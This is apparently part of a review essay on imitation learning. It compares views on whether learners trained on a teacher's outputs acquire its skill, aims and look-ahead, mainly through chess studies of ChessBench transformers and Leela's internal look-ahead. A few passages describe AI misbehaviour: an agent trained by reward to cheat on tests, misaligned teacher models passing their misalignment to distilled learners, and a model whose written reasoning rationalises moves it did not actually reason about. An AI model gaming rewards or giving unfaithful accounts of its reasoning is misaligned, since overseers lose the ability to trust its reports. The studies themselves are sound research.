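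The representation also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent, because it has no consistent beliefs from one article to the next, but can readily act like one of its authors.

Larger models show similar effects. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, although the training data did not include star ratings. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. In another study, language models answered questions that invite popular misconceptions. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers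 to a careful professor, and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories.

These findings support Byrnes's claim that a network can acquire something of the beliefs and aims behind its training text, and that these influence its output. They also fit the simulator account, in which such aims belong to whichever author the text implies. Andreas describes the representations as narrow and specific to particular tasks. The encyclopedia example suggests that if the data had only one author, the network would never need to infer whom it was predicting. Its model of that author's beliefs would shape every article, and its ordinary outputs would not show whether it held A's beliefs or only modeled an A author.

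### When the source is a ruthless optimiser

Byrnes's account of why imitators are mild concerns human sources, but extending it to other sources takes only a small inference. If a learner takes its character from its source, we should not expect a learner trained on the outputs of a ruthless optimiser to be mild. Stockfish will sacrifice any piece if that improves its result, and a learner that predicts it well will do the same. This is harmless in chess, where Byrnes is happy to have ruthless programs. It would matter more if developers trained a language model on the outputs of an AI agent that had learned through rewards to cheat on tests.

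Training a model to predict a system's outputs gives more reason to expect it to copy the system's behaviour than to share its aims. A learner will probably repeat the ruthless choices in its data when it meets similar situations. If it also had the aim behind them, it would find new ruthless choices when those no longer worked. Byrnes expects desires to pass to a learner because they underlie the behaviour, but a network may produce the same outputs in another way.

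*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggests that if training favours simple solutions, the simplest way to imitate a planner's decisions may be to reproduce its planning, at least approximately. One reply is that human data would rule out any hypothesis involving superhuman planning towards a dangerous goal, since people do not behave that way, but this gives no protection when the teacher does. However, Andreas notes that planning programs often rely on branching searches of unlimited length, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot reproduce in general.

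*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides some evidence that a teacher's bad tendencies can pass to a learner. The teachers were misaligned language models, meaning that they behaved contrary to what their developers want. Their misalignment passed to learners even in on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scored tokens that the learner had chosen. It appeared most strongly on the kinds of task on which the teacher had been misaligned. This makes the first half of the inference more plausible but does not test the second, because the study measured misbehaviour in answers and not the pursuit of a goal by new means.

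### Where the views part

The three views disagree, or leave different things open, on several matters of fact:

- How much skill comes with a low loss. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both expect real competence, whereas the distribution-only view promises good predictions only on inputs that are common in the data.
- Whether the learner's internal computation resembles the teacher's. Yudkowsky expects it to differ greatly. Byrnes's account requires at least the habits, beliefs and desires behind the behaviour to carry over, and the loss by itself favours neither outcome.
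- Whether the learner can outperform its sources. Yudkowsky sees no barrier in the training task, while Byrnes ties the learner's competence closely to what its sources can do.
- Whether the learner can pick up the way its teacher learns, as well as what the teacher knows, which Byrnes denies in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026).
- Whether the learner has an objective that persists when the situation changes. On the simulator account, any aim belongs to the character that the input calls up. Byrnes expects the source's desires to shape the learner's behaviour, and Yudkowsky expects the outward behaviour to be a poor guide to whatever lies behind it.
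- Whether a trait can pass through data that have no evident connection with it. If desires carry over only because they underlie the copied behaviour, such data should not transmit them.

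## How much of the teacher's skill the learner acquires

Chess lets researchers directly measure how much skill comes with good predictions, because games produce ratings and a strong engine can judge each move. Ruoss and colleagues released their trained networks and ChessBench, a public dataset of their positions with Stockfish's labels. Other researchers have since tested learners on positions unlike those in the data. Skill is harder to measure in language models, whose answers can sound like the teacher's without being as good.

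### The gap between the learner and Stockfish

The strongest players came from networks that predict the value of a move. Ruoss and colleagues divided the scale of win percentages into 128 equal bins, and the network gives each bin a probability. For each legal move, the program averages the bins, weighted by these probabilities, and plays the move with the highest average. The researchers tested the players in a tournament, with 400 games between each pair, and on 10,000 puzzles, in which a player had to find every move of the solution.

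| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

With a deficit of 412 rating points, the largest network should score about 8.5% against its teacher. It also failed 23 times as many puzzles as Stockfish (4.6% against 0.2%). The teacher was itself a handicapped version of Stockfish, because it had to spend the same time on every legal move, including obviously bad ones. Stockfish's rating was 224 points higher when it could divide about the same total time freely.

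The network did much better against people. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in 174 fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 in 228 games played mostly against other programs. (Its tournament rating is also 2299 because the researchers set the tournament's scale to match.) The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups rarely meet and so may have incompatible ratings, and programs exploit tactical mistakes that people miss. The network sometimes failed to finish games it was clearly winning, so the researchers had Stockfish choose among the winning moves in such positions, which means a small part of the measured strength comes from the teacher.

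Chess masters who reviewed the games found a style unlike Stockfish's. The network attacked aggressively and often sacrificed pieces, sometimes unsoundly, and it tended to choose moves that set the opponent difficult problems. In most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. Imperfect imitation may explain some of this. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and the network's predicted value for each contains some error, so choosing the move with the highest value favours moves that the network has overrated.

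*CHSM8* (2026), which describes a chess transformer that follows instructions about playing style, later tested the three networks in games against Stockfish and rated them at 2403, 2584 and 2505, from smallest to largest. All three were still strong, but the middle one rated higher than the largest. The original finding that strength rises with size seems secure for the step from 9 million weights to 136 million, but less so for the step from 136 million to the largest network.

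### What limits the learner's strength

Size helps only if there is enough data. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on positions from 10,000 games, networks with 7 million weights or more began to overfit, improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 games or a million, the larger networks did better. Depth mattered too. Among small networks with the same number of weights, the one with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. The four-layer network solved only 40.5%, fewer than the two-layer one, so results evidently vary a good deal between training runs.

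A better teacher did not improve a small learner's puzzle-solving. The researchers relabelled the data, giving the teacher up to ten times as much time per move. A network with 9 million weights solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on the labels made with the most time, and 84.0% when trained on those made with the least. The limit at this size was evidently how much the network could learn from the labels, not their quality.

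The mix of positions had a far larger effect. ChessBench includes each position once, although common openings occur in thousands of games. When the researchers sampled positions as often as they occur in real play, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, because much of the training went to a few familiar openings. A learner can therefore match its teacher well on average and still play badly in the positions that decide games.

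Part of the gap to Stockfish comes from the design of the network. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave their transformer one token for each square and let it learn how each pair of squares is related, so that it could treat the two ends of a bishop's diagonal as close. Their network reached 2347 on the ChessBench scale with about a thirtieth of the ChessBench player's computation per move. Most of that reduction comes from running the network once per move and taking the move it ranks highest, while the ChessBench player runs its network once for every legal move, which they estimate at about 20 runs. A single run of their network uses only about 40% less computation than a single run of the ChessBench network.

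*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design further and reached 2374 with one run per move and 2466 with a run for every legal move, compared with 2299 for the largest ChessBench network. The teacher was Leela with search, and the positions came from Leela's self-play games. The teacher, data and architecture all differ from those of ChessBench, so it is unclear which contributed most to the 167-point lead. In a controlled comparison of small networks, the new attention design alone added 83 points over a basic one. The 412-point gap in the original experiment is therefore not a fixed limit on what a network can learn from a searching teacher, although no network in these studies has closed it.

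### Why copying the best move works less well

Ruoss and colleagues also compared the three training targets, using networks with 9 million weights. In the table, the first three columns of results come from networks trained on a million games. The move-value network had about 30 times as many examples as the others from these games, because each position has about 30 legal moves. For the last column, all three networks trained on 40 million examples. Ratings are relative to the network that copied best moves.

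| Target | Stockfish's move chosen | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The amount of data explains all of the advantage of training on move values over position values, and about half of the advantage over training on best moves. With equal numbers of examples, training on best moves still produces a player about 250 points weaker. How often a player chooses Stockfish's move does not predict this gap. The player trained on best moves did so 56.7% of the time and the player trained on position values 58.5%, but the first was 257 points weaker. Presumably its other moves were worse, since best-move labels don't show which alternatives are nearly as good.

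The researchers suspect that training on the teacher's full probabilities would largely close the 250-point gap. But some of the gap may come from what the program does during play rather than from what the network learned. The value players run the network on every legal move, so they do more computation before each choice. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes such players as searching to a depth of one. Several Leela and AlphaZero networks can play with or without checking every move, and this check added between 38 and 233 points in tests by Ruoss and colleagues and by Monroe and colleagues.

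Training on richer labels seems to help. Monroe and colleagues trained their network on the share of its search that Leela gave to each move, which also shows which alternatives were nearly as good. The resulting one-run player was only 92 points behind the version that checks every move. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, a network that learned to predict a series of future moves was 653 points stronger than a transformer that learned only Stockfish's next move. The two networks also generate their moves by different methods, so the training target may explain only part of the difference.

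### Memorisation and approximation

The learner could not have memorised the answers. About 15% of the positions in the ordinary test set appear in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game, but only 1.33% of the puzzle positions do. To win a game, the learner also had to evaluate tens of new positions in a row. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers are a technique for approximating algorithms in general, and more than "mere" recognisers of statistical patterns.

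Ruling out storage still leaves many possibilities. The network could have learned many local regularities, such as that a knight on a certain square is dangerous when the king has castled, and combined them into a good estimate. It could also have learned something closer to a calculation. Both would produce sensible values for new positions that resemble the old ones. The claim that the network approximates Stockfish's algorithm is true of its outputs on such positions. If the claim also means that the network learned a general method, the network should give good estimates for unusual positions too, because Stockfish's search works on any legal position.

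One result shows how closely the learner's competence follows its training. The move-value networks trained only on legal moves, since Stockfish gives no value to illegal ones, so they never needed to learn which moves are legal. When the researchers let one of these networks choose among all 1,968 move codes, it picked a legal move in none of 1,000 opening positions and in 10.5% of puzzles. It plays at a high level only because other software supplies the list of legal moves. The network trained to copy best moves, which are always legal, is a weaker player but learned the rules from those examples. It picked legal moves at least 99.5% of the time.

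The researchers also tested Chess960, or Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled places. The pieces move as usual and the aim is the same, but memorised openings are useless. Their smallest network was rated 2054 on Lichess in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the variant separately, so the 515-point drop is not an exact measure of lost skill, but it is hard to reconcile with the network having learned a general method of evaluating positions.

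### What carries over to unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to copy the best moves in ChessBench. They first removed from the training data all of the roughly 2.5 million positions in which a side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can arise in games when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. They also let the network choose any move, legal or not.

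| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Random positions with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

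The network mostly followed the rules of chess in unfamiliar positions. Even with 15 knights on the board, more than any real game could produce, nine in ten of its moves were legal. In the unusual puzzles, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which must stay put because it shields its own king. It made legal moves in the other 338 positions with a pinned piece. Mészáros and colleagues see this as evidence that the network learned a separate rule for how each piece moves and can apply these rules to new arrangements of pieces.

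The quality of the moves is harder to judge from the table. Puzzles have one correct move, and the network found it almost as often in unusual puzzles as in ordinary ones. It also completed the solutions to 54.7% of the unusual puzzles, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones. A starting position has many good moves, so a player could disagree with Stockfish's first choice most of the time and still play well. The network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves in 89% of Chess960 starting positions, but that shows little because these positions have at most about 20 legal moves. In the positions with 15 knights, it chose a top-ten move only 14% of the time. White's advantage there is so large that other moves may win too, but the network's training no longer seems to have given it any useful guidance.

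Whole games give clearer evidence. The researchers entered the network in a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position. Its rating relative to each of the five was 224 to 253 points lower in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the unfamiliar arrangement of the pieces was still a handicap ten moves later.

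On Lichess, by contrast, the same network had almost the same rating in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the variant weakens them too, while Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way whatever the starting position. If the network and its human opponents get worse by the same amount, its rating does not change.

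The network also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It came last, behind five versions of an engine built for such variants, though it won 107 of its 500 games. It did better as Black, which has the usual pieces, than as White, which has only pawns but still wins by checkmate. Having the usual pieces seems to have helped it more than having the usual aim.

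This network is much weaker than the ChessBench move-value player, so the tests do not show how a stronger learner would do. But Ruoss and colleagues found that a move-value network also performed much worse in Chess960. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to recognise strategic ideas, such as a well-supported knight, from the internal activity of the largest ChessBench network. The best kind of detector was 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960 positions. They attribute the loss to memorised patterns, although a detector trained only on ordinary positions might do worse on new ones even if the network represents the idea well.

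The tests support a narrower conclusion than the one Ruoss and colleagues drew. The learner's skill generalises to new positions of a familiar kind. Its knowledge of the rules extends well beyond those positions, but its ability to choose good moves depends much more on how closely a position resembles the training data. Stockfish, by contrast, can correct a poor initial evaluation by searching.

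### Training language models on engine moves

Language models can also be trained on a chess engine's moves, and because they can write out their reasoning, researchers can compare the skill in their answers with the skill in their explanations. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) started from an open model with 7 billion weights that could barely play and gave a legal move 8% of the time when it wasn't shown a list of legal moves. They fine-tuned copies of it on different kinds of chess text, then used reinforcement learning to reward good final answers to several kinds of chess question.

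One dataset gave only the board and Stockfish's best move. Another gave the best line, four to six moves by alternate sides, followed by the change in Stockfish's evaluation. A third contained program-generated search logs in plain English, which listed candidate moves, replies, evaluations and the reasons for dropping a branch. Other datasets contained explanations by other language models. The researchers scored each legal move by its rank among the alternatives, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

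With equal amounts of training text, a model trained on search logs, which record the teacher's working, did worse than one trained only on the teacher's best moves. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on logs gave legal moves 67% of the time, with an average quality of 0.53, compared with 93% and 0.71 for the model trained on best moves. The logs repeat stock phrases, and a small model trained on them soon predicted 71% of the words and symbols with near certainty, compared with 29% for the best-move data. Most of the text in the logs therefore no longer taught the model anything about chess. A record of the teacher's procedure helps only if predicting it requires the learner to carry out some of that procedure.

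Dionisopoulos and colleagues then trained two models on four times as much text, one on text built around best moves and the other on text built around best lines. The two ended up fairly close in skill, with legal moves in 98% and 93% of cases and average move qualities of 0.82 and 0.75. Their written reasoning differed much more. Another language model scored it out of ten for effectiveness, efficiency and agreement with the chosen move. The best-line model's average rose from 4.9 before reinforcement learning to 5.1 afterwards. The best-move model's average fell from 5.0 to 2.2, although its moves improved greatly.

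In one example, the best-move model wrote about moving its king to safety and bringing its rooks into play, then chose a pawn move it had not mentioned. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful. They suggest that training on bare moves taught the model to choose moves well directly but not to reason equally well in words, and that it may be rationalising a move it has "already decided". Reinforcement learning rewarded the answer but not an honest explanation. The finding depends partly on the judge, whose faithfulness scores agreed only moderately with the two human experts' scores. But the fall in faithfulness is large, and it means that a learner's stated reasons can be a poor guide to where its skill lies.

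The skill was also uneven. The researchers' best model, trained on both datasets in turn, gave better moves on ordinary positions than an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, scoring 0.83 against 0.66. But it solved 14.8% of checkmate problems based on the unusual positions of Mészáros and colleagues, while the larger model solved 78.3%. The smaller model had mostly the skill it learned from its chess data, and far less general ability than the larger one. It also played badly in full games against OpenAI's o3, perhaps because its training had emphasised later stages of the game.

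### When skill passes between language models and when only style does

The best-known warning about distilling language models is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests of knowledge and ability showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised manner but were less often right about the facts. More imitation data of the same kind did not help much, while starting from a larger model did.

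That study covered short answers from one generation of models, and it doesn't show that a learner can't acquire its teacher's skill. The chess networks acquired a great deal of skill from labels but little style. This is partly because ChessBench covers its task densely, with billions of examples, and partly because each label is only a value or a move, so a network can't lower its loss much by learning a manner of presentation. In an ordinary written answer, by contrast, many words are predictable from style alone, and a fact that appears once in the teacher's answers gives the learner little help with other facts.

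In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, the best line that the chess engine Stockfish had found for each puzzle. They told Gemini to write out its reasoning as though it did not know the solution. A model with 4 billion weights went from solving almost no puzzles to solving 40.9% after training on about 40,000 of these explanations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 48.1%, compared with 40.8% for Gemini working alone. The model surpassed Gemini, which had written the explanations, because Stockfish had supplied the moves.

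The improvement was narrower than the puzzle score suggests. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that the same model played 32 full games against eight engines and lost them all. On 1,000 positions from human games, its first move avoided a serious mistake only 38.8% of the time, less often than on puzzles. The model had been trained only on puzzles, in which one move is far better than the rest, and most positions in a game are not like that. Readers could not have told from the fluency of its explanations that it played badly, since another language model rated their fluency 4.94 out of 5, about the same as that of explanations by much stronger players.

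Bhaskar and colleagues wanted a model with both skills, and their method makes it possible to see where each one came from. Their system, QUEEN, connects a Leela chess network to a small language model. The first stage trains only the connection between them, using questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a given square. The researchers then fine-tuned the system on explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, wrote for up to 15,000 positions. The fine-tuned system wrote fluently but recommended weak and illegal moves, and its rating was 1782, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

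Even that much skill depended on the Leela network. When the researchers replaced it with a written description of the board and kept the rest of the training, the share of tactical puzzles in which the first move avoided a serious mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The same explanations taught the language model how to present an analysis in both cases, but the analysis was sound only when the model had access to a network that already evaluated chess positions well.

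The system gained much of the missing skill through further training. In each round, it explained the positions that would follow from three promising moves, and another language model combined these explanations into an account of the original position. Stockfish helped correct the search and filter out accounts that led to worse moves. The system then trained on the remaining accounts. After seven rounds it had gained 915 points, reaching 2697, though *CHSM8* measured only 2354 in its own games. The explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol were not essential. A version that began with simple templates based on Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation rules was stronger at the start, at 2115, and still ahead after three more rounds.

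The seven rounds did not improve every part of the explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, which served as the judge, rated QUEEN and itself equally on whether they considered the right alternatives, but gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of concepts such as forks and pins, compared with 3.61 for itself. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to how the training text is made. The filter compares moves, so a good sequence of moves can pass even when the explanation describes a fork that isn't on the board, and the next version of the system then learns from that mistake.

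## Whether the learner looks ahead as the teacher does

A learner that plays well in familiar positions may have compressed its teacher's searches into pattern recognition, or it may work out some of the following moves itself. Good play in those positions does not show which, so researchers have examined what happens inside a network as it picks a move, mostly in Leela Chess Zero.

### A network trained to predict a search

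Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, as Monroe and Chalmers describe. Its neural network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. In normal play, these outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations one position at a time. The search visits a move more often if the policy favours it or if it leads to positions with good predicted values. The engine then plays the move with the most visits.

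*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how this search serves as a teacher. In AlphaZero-style training, the engine plays against itself, and the policy learns to predict each move's share of the search's visits. If 600 of 800 visits went to one move, the target for that move is 75%. The policy therefore has to predict, in a single run, the result of a search that examined many positions. The search also uses the network it is training, so teacher and learner improve together.

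Most of these studies use a network that was trained slightly differently. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Its teacher therefore did not change in response to it, which makes the case closer to training on Stockfish's labels. But this teacher may be easier to imitate than Stockfish, because the targets show how the search divided its visits among all the moves and because a neural network much like the learner guided that search.

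Jenner and colleagues turn off the external search and study the policy network alone, so any look-ahead they find must happen within its 15 layers. The network has 109 million weights and solves puzzles about as well as the largest ChessBench network. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, and it computes a move's score only from the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that it would also store information about future moves on the squares involved.

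### Probing and activation patching

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as a future move, from a network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network's layers compute for a given input. If a simple probe is accurate, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. A probe can also learn to compute much of the answer itself, so researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

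Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version in which the best move is different. They then run it on the original again, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the right move becomes less probable, the original activations carried information that the network needed. The usual measure is the fall in the move's log odds, which for a probability p are

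ln [p / (1 − p)].

For example, a fall of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%. In a related method called ablation, the researchers set part of the network's activity to zero.

The altered position has to be chosen carefully, because a change that ruins the best move for an obvious reason will affect many parts of the network, including parts unrelated to look-ahead. To filter out such changes, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 weights. They tried adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, and kept changes that made the main network abandon the best move but hardly affected the weak one.

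### Future moves inside Leela's network

In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move, although neither the knight move nor the pawn capture involves that square.

Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles. They dropped those that the weak network could solve, those that the main network got wrong, and those in which the opponent's reply was hard to predict. The results therefore concern difficult positions with one clear line of play, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

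In these puzzles, patching the landing square of the third half-move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the first half-move's landing square and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

They then looked for how this information reaches the first move. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which separately carry information between squares. One head, L12H12, often carries information from the third half-move's landing square to the first's. Setting that connection to zero changes only one of about 1.5 million numbers, but it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing all 4,095 other connections in the same head had much less effect.

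Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece, such as "knight heads", which connect squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third half-move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would arrive there. In puzzles with longer lines, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads seem to help the network compute what the piece would do after it arrived.

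Finally, a probe identified the third half-move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The probe alone shows only that the network contains this information, but together with the interventions it is good evidence that the network represents a specific future move and uses it to choose the present one.

The effects were weaker, however, in the 17% of selected puzzles where the first two half-moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, the connection in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of that head. In the other 83%, both half-moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In the podcast interview *38.3* (2024), Filan asked Jenner about puzzles that showed no effect at all. Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always takes place but has little influence when simpler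 rules already settle the move.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the player's third and fourth moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves. Accuracy for the seventh half-move was low, but still higher than for a random network, and Cruz puts the limit of the network's look-ahead near this point.

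The effect of patching a future move's landing square depended heavily on where the pieces landed. It was strong when the two half-moves before that move both landed on one other square, as in a sacrifice and capture. It was moderate when all three landed on different squares, and weak when the player's move landed where the opponent had just moved. The same ordering appeared for the third and fifth half-moves, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different distances. Some heads also seem to be specialised, with L12H12 mattering more in lines that end in checkmate and L12H17 in lines that do not.

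Jenner and colleagues had examined only single lines of play, and they reserve the word "search" for a process that compares several. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good lines a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third half-move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, so the way both lines continue affects the choice between them.

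Jenner told Filan about a similar, informal test. In a few positions with two ways to begin a checkmating sequence, the network still predicted a win when the researchers interfered with either first move alone, but not when they interfered with both. A network should behave this way if it represents that one route to checkmate is enough. Jenner's team never turned the test into a systematic experiment.

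### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

A reader commenting on Jenner's online post about the study, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argued that a network could produce these results by recognising multi-move patterns. It might learn that the knight move to g6 often works when the black king is on h8 and a white rook can reach the h-file, and then learn the exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would worsen its play too.

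On this view, the two kinds of network differ in how well they generalise. If no training game had contained the block on h6, a network that relied on the pattern would still recommend the knight move, while one that followed the line to its end could find the block by combining what it knew about bishops and checks. The commenter proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced checkmate, but leaving one type of checkmate out of the second task only. If the network looks ahead, it could still find that checkmate by following the moves it predicts.

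Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between pattern matching and planning. A network might learn an exception for one square, for a whole file, for every rook checkmate, or for any trapped piece, and at some point it becomes hard to say that it is merely recognising patterns. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle because the same attention heads are involved in many different positions. Cruz's finding that mechanisms recur at different distances supports this, but Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

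Tests on unfamiliar positions bear more directly on the commenter's point. Mészáros and colleagues' Stockfish-trained network did well on puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, though those pieces may have mattered little to the tactics. It did much worse against Stockfish at Chess960. These results fit a mixture of general mechanisms and memorised patterns better than either alone.

### Correct lines that the network does not play

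A network can also carry out some look-ahead and then choose a different move. Sandmann and colleagues studied this in the same Leela network with the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if its remaining layers were skipped. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. Using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

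The tests for look-ahead found similar but somewhat smaller effects on these puzzles. The landing square of the third half-move was again unusually important, and probes identified that half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the look-ahead worked but something else overrode it.

The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, since 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice and the network usually played a quiet move instead. To test this, they adjusted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The adjusted network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original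 had solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that every recovered solution came from look-ahead. With the adjustment, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a general push towards attacking moves would solve some of them even without look-ahead. The final layer also usually helps. In a tournament between versions of the network that used the output at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670.

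Sandmann and colleagues then tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that would have produced the training targets. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles, so the teacher would almost always have given the right answer. The learner probably never trained on these positions, and seems to have applied a preference that works well in ordinary play. Its value output was more accurate than its choice of move. In 97% of cases, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move, so even a search one half-move deep could have corrected the choice.

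The results make it risky to judge a network's abilities from its output alone. *Playing Dumb* (2026) tests whether networks that imitate weaker players retain knowledge that could support stronger moves.

### Separate evidence for each candidate move

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the computation in BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "this square is covered by an enemy rook". They identified the features that most affected each candidate move's probability and traced how those features influenced one another.

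The network's two leading moves depended on largely different features. On average, only 7% of the features that ranked in the top 100 by influence for either move did so for both. This overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.4% when the two were close. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, meaning that the network evaluates each move separately. The term does not imply that the network follows several long lines and compares where they end. The output design encourages this separation because it computes each move's score from that move's start and end squares.

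One of their examples shows how different the network's method of choosing a move can be from a search. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. The probability depended partly on the h7 pawn being undefended. When the researchers altered the network's activations to indicate that a rook defended h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. But it also depended on a white pawn on g2 that has no bearing on the checkmate. When they suppressed the feature that detects this pawn, the probability rose to 90.6%.

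A search that tried the queen move would find that it left Black no legal reply and ended the game, wherever White's other pawns stood. The network treated the checkmate like any other attractive move, which other considerations could outweigh. This is a single position, but it fits with the many short checkmates among the forgotten puzzles.

The evidence from Leela therefore supports look-ahead in some positions, most clearly in forcing lines with sacrifices, but it does not show that the network copied its teacher's algorithm. The tree search evaluates each position it reaches, passes the results back to the first move and keeps going for as long as time allows. Nobody has found those steps in the network, whose look-ahead fades within a few moves and competes with general preferences. The evidence also does not establish that Leela has the objective of winning. In the discussion of the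 post, Jenner wrote that the results could not distinguish a network "trying" to win from one with some other objective that usually goes along with winning.

### The transformers trained on Stockfish's labels

No one seems to have published a test for future moves inside the ChessBench networks, so the evidence on whether they look ahead is indirect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that they may, because the largest is similar to Leela's in design and strength. A commenter on Jenner's post noted that small ChessBench networks stop improving at about eight layers, which might mean that extra layers do not produce deeper look-ahead.

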